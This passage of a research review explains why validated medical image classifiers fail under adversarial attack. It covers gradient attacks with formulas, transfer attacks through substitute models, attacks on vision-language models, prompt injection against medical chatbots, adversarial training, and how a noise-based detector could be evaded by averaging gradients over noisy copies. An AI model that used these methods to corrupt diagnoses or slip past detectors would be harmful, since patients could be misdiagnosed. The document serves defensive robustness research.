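# Why medical AI that passes validation can fail under deliberate attack

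## What validation measures and what an attack measures

Medical AI is software that learns from past cases or from text and then helps with diagnosis, treatment or the paperwork around them. Some programs take a scan or a set of laboratory values and return a label or a probability. Others, such as chatbots built on large language models, produce text. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices that met its requirements for marketing.

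Developers mostly test medical AI by running it on collected cases and counting the errors. Security researchers deliberately change the cases until the software fails. A program can do very well on the first test and very badly on the second, in large part because the two tests estimate different quantities.

### An X-ray classifier on its way to approval

Suppose a company wants a program to find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. It collects tens of thousands of films labelled by radiologists and adjusts the program's parameters (its internal numbers) until the output matches the labels. The program gives each film a score between 0 and 1, and reports a pneumothorax if the score is above a threshold the company sets, say 0.50.

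Three figures usually describe how well this works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

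The company's first figures come from the films it trained on, so they make the program look better than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) refitted a model of death after injury to many random subsets of one trial's data in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. With small subsets, the AUC on the training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the model fitted to all 20,207 patients.

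Internal validation corrects for this. In one common form, cross-validation, the company divides its films into groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each group has been left out once. This checks for overfitting, in which the program learns quirks of the training films that do not recur in other patients. External validation uses films from new patients, either from a later period or from other hospitals, to check whether the program still works when the population and equipment differ. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) defines validation as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied its data.

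Design inspection comes next. Reviewers examine the documents, the architecture and the test results without trying to make the program fail. A careful reviewer can catch many problems this way, such as films of the same patient appearing in both the training set and the test set, or an external test that never took place. Such gaps are common. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models, and only 9.8% had been evaluated on data from external sites.

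Suppose our company has done everything properly and wins approval. Its program is now "validated". Collins and colleagues dislike that word because readers may think it means the program is fit for clinical use, when performance will vary with place and time and nobody can prove a model valid everywhere. Validation is also limited because every film in those datasets came from an ordinary examination, and nobody had altered any of them to fool the program.

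### The average and the worst case

Write *x* for a film, *y* for its correct label and *f* for the program. Let the loss *L* be 1 when the program is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *P* be the population of patients. Validation estimates the average loss over that population:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,L(f(x),y)\,\big]$$

On a set of test films, one minus the average loss is the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered cases that the program gets right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula. Let *S* be the set of changes that the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel's brightness by more than 2% of the full range, and let δ be one such change, a perturbation. The quantity of interest becomes:

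$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The attacker picks the most damaging change for each patient separately, and the resulting error is then averaged over patients. Robust accuracy is one minus this average error. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave a film unchanged, but high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum robust accuracy.

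The worst case is also harder to measure than the average. The company can estimate the average by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand films and taking the mean. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. Somebody has to search for the change that causes the largest error on each film, and there are usually far too many permitted changes to try them all. If the search finds nothing, the program may be robust or the search may have been poor, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one.

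Random trials do not replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who knows where to look needs only one test.

A toy example with ten films shows how much the two accuracies can differ. Five patients have a pneumothorax and five do not. The threshold is 0.50, and the permitted changes can raise or lower any film's score by up to 0.10.

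| Film | Truth | Score | Result | Score after attack | Result after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | 0.58 | right | 0.48 | wrong |
| 2 | disease | 0.56 | right | 0.46 | wrong |
| 3 | disease | 0.55 | right | 0.45 | wrong |
| 4 | disease | 0.53 | right | 0.43 | wrong |
| 5 | disease | 0.48 | wrong | 0.48 | wrong |
| 6 | healthy | 0.47 | right | 0.57 | wrong |
| 7 | healthy | 0.46 | right | 0.56 | wrong |
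| 8 | healthy | 0.45 | right | 0.55 | wrong |
| 9 | healthy | 0.44 | right | 0.54 | wrong |
| 10 | healthy | 0.42 | right | 0.52 | wrong |

On the unaltered films, the program has a clean accuracy of 90%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%. Its AUC is a perfect 1 because every diseased film scores above every healthy one. Its robust accuracy is 0%. If random noise of the same size replaces the attacker, shifting each score by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.10 to +0.10, the program gets 73% right on average. A developer who tested only with noise would see a moderate decline and would not know that an attacker could leave every film misclassified.

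In this example, anyone who looked at the scores would notice that they cluster around the threshold. Real networks' scores do not show this warning sign. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a pneumothorax classifier that was right on 94.9% of unaltered films, with an average confidence of 96.1%, and right on none of them after pixel changes too small for a person to see. More internal validation would not have helped, because it exists to catch overfitting, which they say does not cause failures of this kind.

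### Describing an attacker

A robust accuracy of 0% means little without knowing what the attacker was allowed to do. An attacker who can submit any image, for example, can make an X-ray classifier fail with a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model part of any robustness claim, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal matters as much as the limits because it determines which errors are useful. A surgeon who wants to bill for needless operations has to make healthy patients look ill, not the reverse. With a threat model, researchers can report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker causes the intended failure within a stated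 number of attempts.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defend white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst adversary, though few fraudsters will ever hold a company's parameters. White-box attacks are also relevant to medicine because, as Finlayson and colleagues observe, nearly all successful medical image classifiers descend from a small set of public networks, so an outsider can train a similar model, attack it, and submit the altered images to the real one.

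Red-teaming is the general name for deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the system's answers or designs around its defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the attacker to start only after the defence is fixed, and they compare this stage to the final evaluation of a model on its test data. They also recommend running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. If one attack defeats the first half of the test images and another defeats the second half, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they reduce it to 0%.

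An attacker can target a model's training data, its input, or, if it takes them, its instructions. In data poisoning, someone plants false or manipulated examples in the training data, and the finished model may still look normal on ordinary tests. An attack on the input alters what the model is given to analyze, such as the film with altered pixels. Prompt injection targets the instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can insert words that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted evidence. A chatbot that interviews patients is exposed to prompt injection, but our X-ray classifier is not, because it accepts no text.

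### Who would want to

Most of the motives that researchers propose are financial. American insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some providers already choose whichever codes pay best. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only when a validated program confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter borderline images, where even experts disagree about the diagnosis and a reviewer would struggle to prove tampering. They cite a real dishonest dermatologist in Florida, who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Similar tampering could help a drug company whose trial depends on automated tumour measurements, or an insurer that wants fewer patients to qualify for eye surgery.

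*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on health-care AI, classifies potential attackers by their access. Patients increasingly supply their own data through telemedicine, and might falsify it to hide a stigmatised condition or to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians can query the program and control what goes into it. Insurers may have the strongest financial incentive but little access, and would probably need an accomplice. Criminals can shut down a diagnostic system or poison its training data, either for ransom or purely as sabotage. Once software can order drugs, obtaining them becomes another motive for attack. Xian and colleagues' example specification for a pharmacy chatbot that generates medication requests includes a test that it refuses to supply prescription medicines.

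Matthew Lungren, a radiology AI specialist at Stanford, objected to the billing scenarios in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), saying that there were a lot of easier ways to defraud the system. His objection is reasonable. Chang and colleagues cite a recent US prosecution of 193 defendants over health-care fraud with $1.6 billion in actual losses, and phantom billing (charging for services that no patient received) requires no altered images. Balendran, Beji and colleagues go further in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (2025), writing that adversarial attacks do not occur in real clinical settings.

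That last claim has weak support. Balendran and colleagues did not look for incidents; they inferred it because the people who make adversarial examples are usually the people who develop or validate models. Their database search also dates from March 2023 and covers almost nothing on foundation models, which matters because typing a misleading sentence into a chatbot takes far less skill than computing a pixel pattern. There is little evidence either way on how often anyone attacks medical AI in practice. But fraud is not the only reason to test. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary who is trying hard cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen accidents will not do so either. Lungren himself wanted medical AI to face more rigorous tests before release, including attacks.

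### Attack and ordinary drift

Programs also get worse without an attack. Guan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the data can shift. The patients may change, as when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly people for a younger group. The disease may become more common, as in an outbreak. New guidelines may also attach a different diagnosis to the same findings. A new scanner can have a similar effect by changing how the images look. The decline is often gradual and can be hard to spot. In one study, seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk equally well over nine years, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes.

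External validation and monitoring are meant to detect differences between hospitals and changes over time. Films from a second hospital give at least a rough idea of how a third hospital's will differ. After approval, a monitoring team can compare recent inputs with those from an earlier reference period and raise an alarm when the statistical distance between them exceeds a set limit. Where the true diagnoses are available, the team can also compare current accuracy with accuracy during validation.

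An attacker picks each film, so the films are not a sample of any population. Guan and colleagues therefore classify adversarial inputs separately from drift, grouping them with anomalies that affect single cases and can cause sudden, severe failures. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction by leaving ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks.

Monitoring can easily miss a careful attacker. Suppose our approved program reads 10,000 films a month at 90% accuracy, and someone alters 20 of them so that the program misreads them all. The monthly accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the 0.3 points or so that it typically moves by chance.

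## Image classifiers that score well and fail after small pixel changes

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues published a warning in *Science*, drawn from their work on a pneumothorax classifier. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a later review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises the technical side of their argument. Besides the disputed diagnoses and the shared network designs, they pointed to how standardised medical images are. Someone who alters a road sign to fool a self-driving car has to allow for changing light and viewing angles. Hospitals take chest X-rays in much the same way every time, and an attacker who can edit the file knows exactly what the program will receive.

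Later experiments have explained much of why accurate classifiers fail so easily, and have shown that the damage depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

### How a gradient attack works

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. A small correction usually leaves the 0-or-1 loss that defines accuracy unchanged, so developers train with a smooth loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. For each film, the training software computes the gradient of this loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

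A gradient attack reverses this calculation by changing the image instead of the model's parameters. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The film still shows the same lungs, unlike a forged scan, in which someone has added or erased signs of disease to deceive the radiologist too.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the two most common versions on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, changes a film *x* with label *y* like this:

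$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function reduces it to +1 or −1 for each pixel. Every pixel therefore gets brighter or darker by the same amount ε, regardless of the size of its gradient.

One step would be enough if the gradient stayed the same for every permitted change, but in a deep network it shifts as the image shifts. The repeated version, projected gradient descent, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. After each step it trims back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value:

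$$x^{(i+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(i)} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)}),y)\big)\Big\}$$

Bortsova and colleagues took 20 such steps per image. Other attacks have no preset limit and search for the smallest change that causes an error.

### Why a noise test misses the weakness

A classifier simple enough to check by hand shows why these attacks are powerful. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of disease. In this example, the film is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker changes each pixel by 4/255 of the full brightness range, or about 1.6%.

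Any one pixel is almost irrelevant, since changing it moves the score by only 0.000016. But the attacker can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, so that all 50,176 effects point the same way:

$$50{,}176 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.79$$

Now flip a coin for each pixel instead. The changes are exactly as large, but about half push the score up and half push it down, and they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains (one standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224:

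$$224 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.0035$$

With the usual conversion from score to probability, a film with a score of 0.40 has a 60% probability of disease. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.39 and the probability to 40%, which flips the diagnosis. The coin-flip change moves the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points in 19 of 20 trials. A random pattern would have to be 224 standard deviations from the average to match the attack, so the program would pass any practical test with random noise of this size.

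Bortsova and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of an attack's pixel changes matters. They computed an attack for each image, then shuffled its pixel changes into random positions, keeping their values. In detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, a multi-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.56, while the shuffled version left it at 0.87. For chest X-rays, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.57, and the shuffled version had no measurable effect. Shuffled changes did much harm only on retinal photographs. There, the largest one-step changes, three times as big, lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.33 when left in place and to 0.73 when shuffled.

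### A one-step attack on a COVID-19 classifier

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited DenseNet121, a public network design that also underlies the chest X-ray program CheXNet. They used 600 films to adapt it to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. It classified 89.3% of 150 other films correctly. After a one-step white-box attack at the smallest size they tried, 2.1% of the brightness range, its accuracy fell to 62.0%. Accuracy fell most on normal films, from 78% to 42%, and the program labelled 24 of those 50 films as pneumonia. The share of COVID-19 cases it detected fell from 100% to 72%.

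In Gabriel and Yusuf's table, accuracy rises from 62.0% at the smallest change to 64.0% at the next size up, then declines to 34.7% at the largest, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. This contradicts their statement that accuracy fell monotonically as the changes grew. The rise amounts to three films out of 150 and could easily be chance, but true robust accuracy cannot rise when the limit is loosened, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make smaller ones. The one-step attack always moves each pixel by the full amount, so it can overshoot a region where the program would have failed. The 62.0% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy at the smallest change, and a repeated attack would probably have produced a lower figure.

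They also suggest that clinical AI may already be failing in routine use, because scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission errors can change pixels by about as much as their attack did. This doesn't follow, since two changes of the same size can differ enormously in effect, as the shuffled attacks show, and there is no reason to expect a compression artefact to line up with the network's gradient. Ordinary image degradation can do serious damage, but researchers have to measure that by testing on images degraded in these ordinary ways.

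Gabriel and Yusuf also tested defences in the audit and report that three failed, but they give results for only two. A majority vote over five shifted or flipped copies of each film raised accuracy to 72.7%. Blurring the attacked films lowered it to 34.7%, below the accuracy with no defence. They take this as evidence that blurring destroys fine textures the network needs, which is plausible, but they do not report accuracy on blurred, unattacked films. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the blur alone. They acknowledge that training on 600 films may have led to overfitting, and that assuming an attacker has full access to the network may overstate the real risk.

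### Faint patterns that predict the diagnosis

Some of the patterns that attackers exploit with such faint changes may be real signs of the correct label, present in ordinary images but invisible to people. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Kiel University, tested this explanation. If it is right, a vulnerable network has not necessarily learned something false, and more data or better validation may not correct the vulnerability.

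A useful feature is any property of an image that correlates with its label. It is robust if it still correlates with the correct class after the worst permitted change to the pixels, and nonrobust if that change makes it correlate with another class. The outline of a kidney is robust, because no change of 1.6% per pixel will turn it into the outline of a liver. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels may be nonrobust.

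A normally trained network uses both kinds, so its accuracy says nothing about how much either contributes. To separate them, Mouton and colleagues borrowed an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues had devised for everyday photographs:

1. They trained a network in the usual way and kept the training images that it classified correctly.
2. For each of these they picked a class at random. They then ran a 100-step attack, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, to make the network assign the image to that class.
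3. They relabelled the altered image with the random class. An image of tumour tissue might now carry the label "muscle". To a pathologist it would look like the same tumour, wrongly labelled.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The visible content of the new training set is unrelated to the labels, and only the faint patterns that the attack inserted still match them. If those patterns were quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing useful from them and would do no better than chance on the real test images.

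The second network clearly beat guessing on all five tasks, which came from MedMNIST, a public benchmark of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On a two-class set of pneumonia X-rays it reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. The other three tasks used retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. So a network trained only on images that appeared mislabelled learned to classify correctly labelled ones, using patterns no pathologist would notice.

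Those patterns did not protect against an attack. Mouton and colleagues attacked the ordinary networks and the networks trained on relabelled images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, again at 4/255 per pixel. Both kinds of network had zero accuracy on four of the five tasks and at most 0.04% on the fifth.

Ordinary validation favours features that an attacker can flip, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images and carry the same faint patterns. A network that uses these patterns gets more of the held-out images right than one that ignores them, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep one that relies on them. Collecting more images from that source won't help, because the patterns do predict the label there. In each of the five tasks, the network that could use every feature was the most accurate on unaltered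 images.

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than anything a radiologist would read, and much of the visible evidence may disappear at that size. Mouton and colleagues tested only one design, a convolutional network, and only on classification. They expect similar results from larger images and newer designs but have not shown them. Doubling the permitted pixel change to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern.

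### Training on attacked images, and what it costs

The most direct defence is to train the network on attacked images. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues derived from their worst-case formula, attacks the current version of the network at every stage of training and then corrects the parameters so that the network labels the altered images properly. Mouton and colleagues used a variant with this loss:

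$$L_{\text{total}} = \ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^{*})\big)$$

The first term penalises mistakes on unaltered images. The second measures how far the predicted probabilities shift under the attacker's best perturbation δ\*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number β, here 5, is the weight on the second term. A network can keep the second term small only by relying less on features that a small change can flip. Training had to run a ten-step attack before each correction, so it took about ten times as much computation.

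The defence worked, though only in part. These are the balanced accuracies of the adversarially trained networks:

| Task | Unaltered images | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-ray) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scan) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slice) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

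The defence raised accuracy under attack from roughly zero to between 57% and 74%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 to 12 percentage points across the five tasks. On the tissue images, accuracy fell by more than 12 points from the 88.55% reached with ordinary training. On the retinal scans, it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%.

A developer might reject adversarial training because it lowers accuracy on untouched tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. On tampered images, it raises accuracy from practically zero to 57.45%. If tampering is spread evenly over the classes, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks have the same overall accuracy when about 18% of the images are tampered with. No plausible fraudster would tamper with that many, so the ordinary network will nearly always have the higher average accuracy. The case for adversarial training therefore has to rest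 on the harm done by the particular errors an attacker chooses, which average accuracy does not measure.

Adversarial training can also help when there is no attacker. Mouton and colleagues tested all the networks on copies of the test images with blur, altered contrast, noise, JPEG compression and similar corruptions. The ordinary network's accuracy on tissue images fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% on the corrupted images. On corrupted retinal scans, the ordinary network scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. Pneumonia X-rays were the only task where adversarial training gave no such advantage. These were artificial corruptions rather than images from another hospital, and the ordinary networks had not been trained on blurred or noisy copies, which might have closed some of the gap. Even so, a developer who ran such a test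 would have found a weakness that accuracy on clean images did not reveal.

The loss of performance from adversarial training may vary by task. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, applied adversarial training to a program that stands in for human readers when hospitals set the radiation dose of a CT scanner. The program analyzes scans of a plastic block with faint cylinders inside, gives a confidence score for whether a cylinder is present, and marks its location. An attack that searched for the smallest effective change succeeded against the confidence score in 52% of cases before adversarial training and 7% afterwards. The program's performance at detecting and locating the cylinders did not decline by a statistically significant amount.

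The task may be one reason. An image of a pale disc on uniform plastic contains few hidden clues, so a network can stop using them with little loss of accuracy, whereas tissue images are full of texture. Other details also weaken this evidence. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of its changes. Such attacks usually succeed nearly every time against an undefended network, so the starting success rate of 52% may reflect a poor search. The one-step attack almost never fooled the improved program with changes of about a hundredth of the pixel scale or less, but it still succeeded about 60% of the time with changes of around a tenth.

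Balli and colleagues also found that a form of the defence that needs less computation failed. In each cycle, they attacked the program once, added the altered scans to the training data, and retrained it. Repeating this cycle did not make the program more robust. Robustness improved only when they computed new attacks against the current parameters throughout training. A network trained on a fixed set of altered images learns to handle those images, but the next attacker will compute different ones.

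### When the attacker has only a substitute

Most of these attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker had access to the network's internals. An outsider has to compute the attack on a similar network instead. That attack can also work on the target if both networks respond to the same faint patterns. The relabelling experiment gives reason to expect that they often will, because the patterns are in the images rather than specific to one network. Bortsova and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that separately trained networks tend to learn similar boundaries between healthy and diseased images.

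They then measured how much the attacker needs to know. They split each collection of training images into two halves with no patients in common, and used two network designs. They always trained the target model on the first half. The table gives the target's AUC after attacks that changed pixels by at most 1% of the brightness range, averaged over both designs and over the one-step and repeated attacks.

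| The attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

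An attacker who has a classifier's design and training images, but not its parameters, can make it perform worse than guessing. An attacker who has neither the design nor the images can still do damage, but far less. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical AI let the attacker train on the same images as the target, so they overstated the danger to a classifier built on private data.

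Another experiment tested the effect of pre-training. Developers often start from a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and then adapt it to medical images. For the retinal task, this raised the AUC on unaltered images from 0.86 to 0.94, but it also made the program far easier to attack. When both target and substitute had started from ImageNet, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.00 if they shared a design, meaning that every diseased eye scored below every healthy one, and to 0.24 if their designs differed. When the substitute had not started from ImageNet, the AUC stayed at 0.80 or above.

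Pre-training therefore improved the validation result the most, but it also made the networks easier for outsiders to attack. In the lymph node task, however, pre-training did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less effectively between two pre-trained networks than between two networks trained from scratch. Bortsova and colleagues suspect that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when that is useful for the new task, and that attacks exploit what pre-trained networks both retain.

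A small private dataset does not necessarily protect a program either. Among retinal programs trained on about 3,900 images that the attacker did not have, the one pretrained on ImageNet fell from an AUC of 0.88 to 0.13 under attack. The one trained from scratch barely changed, but its AUC on unaltered images was only 0.61, so it had little performance to lose. A lymph node program trained from scratch on a small set was a better example of resistance, because its AUC started at 0.81 and dropped only to 0.78.

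Based on this evidence, Bortsova and colleagues advise companies not to publish details of their network design and training data, and to consider avoiding standard components. They want evaluation methods to be public, since outsiders need them to judge whether a system is safe, and they present secrecy as a supplement to real defences. That seems right, because departing staff or leaked documents can reveal a design, and a program that is safe only while its design is secret has not been shown to be robust.

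Bortsova and colleagues also dispute an earlier conclusion by Ma and colleagues, based on white-box attacks, that medical systems are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs. When attackers used a substitute model instead, the changes tended to become visible before the attack reached full strength. How visible they were is uncertain, because the Bortsova paper's first authors judged this themselves, using a sample of images and a computed similarity score. Bortsova and colleagues say a proper test would need medical experts who do not know which images are altered.

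More recent work on substitutes covers newer kinds of model, but its quality varies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested 3,500 combinations of networks, attacks and medical image sets. For vision transformers, a design that has replaced convolutional networks in many uses, it reports that 84.5% to 100% of attacks carried over from one network to another. But the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, not on the medical tasks. Curl and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the network misclassifies the altered image, and a network that never learned to read X-rays will misclassify them even without an attack. We can therefore learn little from these figures about working medical classifiers.

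*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, but for a different kind of system: vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write a report. Ghosh and colleagues computed pixel changes using four public image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers, and then sent the altered images to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered only the background outside the diagnostically important region, by up to 16/255 per pixel, four times the limit in the Kiel study. In a smaller test with 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one specialised medical model misclassify images more than 90% of the time.

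Their main results need more caution. GPT-4 scored how far each report had shifted towards a false but plausible diagnosis, so the scores are not error rates. For an open model called QwenVL, the score was 0.43 when the limit was 4/255 and 0.74 at 16/255. For GPT-5, the best competing attack has a combined score of 0.225 in the text but 0.330 in the table, which makes the claimed improvement hard to trust. Ghosh and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but the three medical interns who compared the images rated their quality at 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means a noticeable disturbance and 5 means no visible difference. The study does show that public components can be used to attack commercial models, but not that the attacks are invisible.

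### A detector that supposedly cannot be evaded

A hospital might try to catch altered images before acting on the classifier's result, instead of making the classifier itself robust. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no extra training. The program classifies the image, adds a little random noise, and classifies it again. It repeats this eight times and takes the median result. The noise hardly affects the prediction for a genuine image, but it often disrupts an attack's carefully arranged pixel changes, and the prediction shifts back towards the correct class. The program flags the image if the shift exceeds twice the standard deviation seen in genuine images.

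The tests covered chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of genuine ones. Its best single result was 99.8%. For a hospital, the false alarms may matter more than the misses. If 20 of 10,000 films in a month are altered, a detector with the average rates would flag about 19 of them, along with about 300 genuine films. Someone would have to check all of these by hand, and roughly 94% would be false alarms.

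The paper's most ambitious claim is that the method combines high effectiveness with "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". Such an attack would have to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reason that an attack that survives noise is hard to create, but they report no attempt to create one. All four of their attacks targeted only the classifier.

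Their procedure also made the attacks easier to detect. Each attack that worked in repeated steps stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. This left the image just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the prediction back. A real attacker could keep going. They also excluded failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified from the start. When they included both for one chest X-ray network, the detector caught 86.1%, compared with about 99% in the main results for that network. Part of this drop is harmless, since a failed attack changes no diagnosis, but it suggests how much the exclusions raised the main results.

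Noise does not always undo an attack. With the linear classifier described earlier, random noise would shift the score of an attacked film slightly up or down, just as it would for a genuine one, and the wrong diagnosis would stand. The detector works on real networks because they are not linear. The wrong answer often holds only in a small region around the attacked image, and noise moves the image out of it. An attacker who knows this can look for a larger region by computing the gradient over many noisy copies of the film and choosing changes that work on most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of averaging to defeat defences that randomise the input.

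Nobody appears to have tried that attack on this detector, but there are reasons to doubt that the detector would hold up well. Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who take a detector into account can easily get around it if it relies on a network's uncertainty, and noise-induced swings are a closely related signal. Ghosh and colleagues put their altered images through input defences that included random noise, and the score on QwenVL fell from about 0.75 to about 0.51. The noise weakened the attack but did not stop it, even though nobody had designed the attack to survive noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their method would do less well against visible patches added to an image, but they expect radiologists to notice those.

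## Altered scans and misleading advice that clinicians did not notice

Clinicians are supposed to review everything the software produces and overrule it when it is wrong, which takes much more than spotting visible patches on an image. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, writes that medical AI goes into use on the assumption that a physician will catch its mistakes. This assumption also affects regulation. FDA guidance from January 2026 leaves software outside device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article by an emergency physician who works for an AI company.

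Clinician review has a good chance of working against small pixel changes, because a radiologist who reads the scan herself will still see a healthy lung where the software reports disease. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this point about mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, and consider changes to the anatomy shown in the image a harder test. Two experiments with forged scans have examined that case. A more recent experiment left the patient's data unchanged and altered the advice physicians received.

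### Lung nodules added and removed

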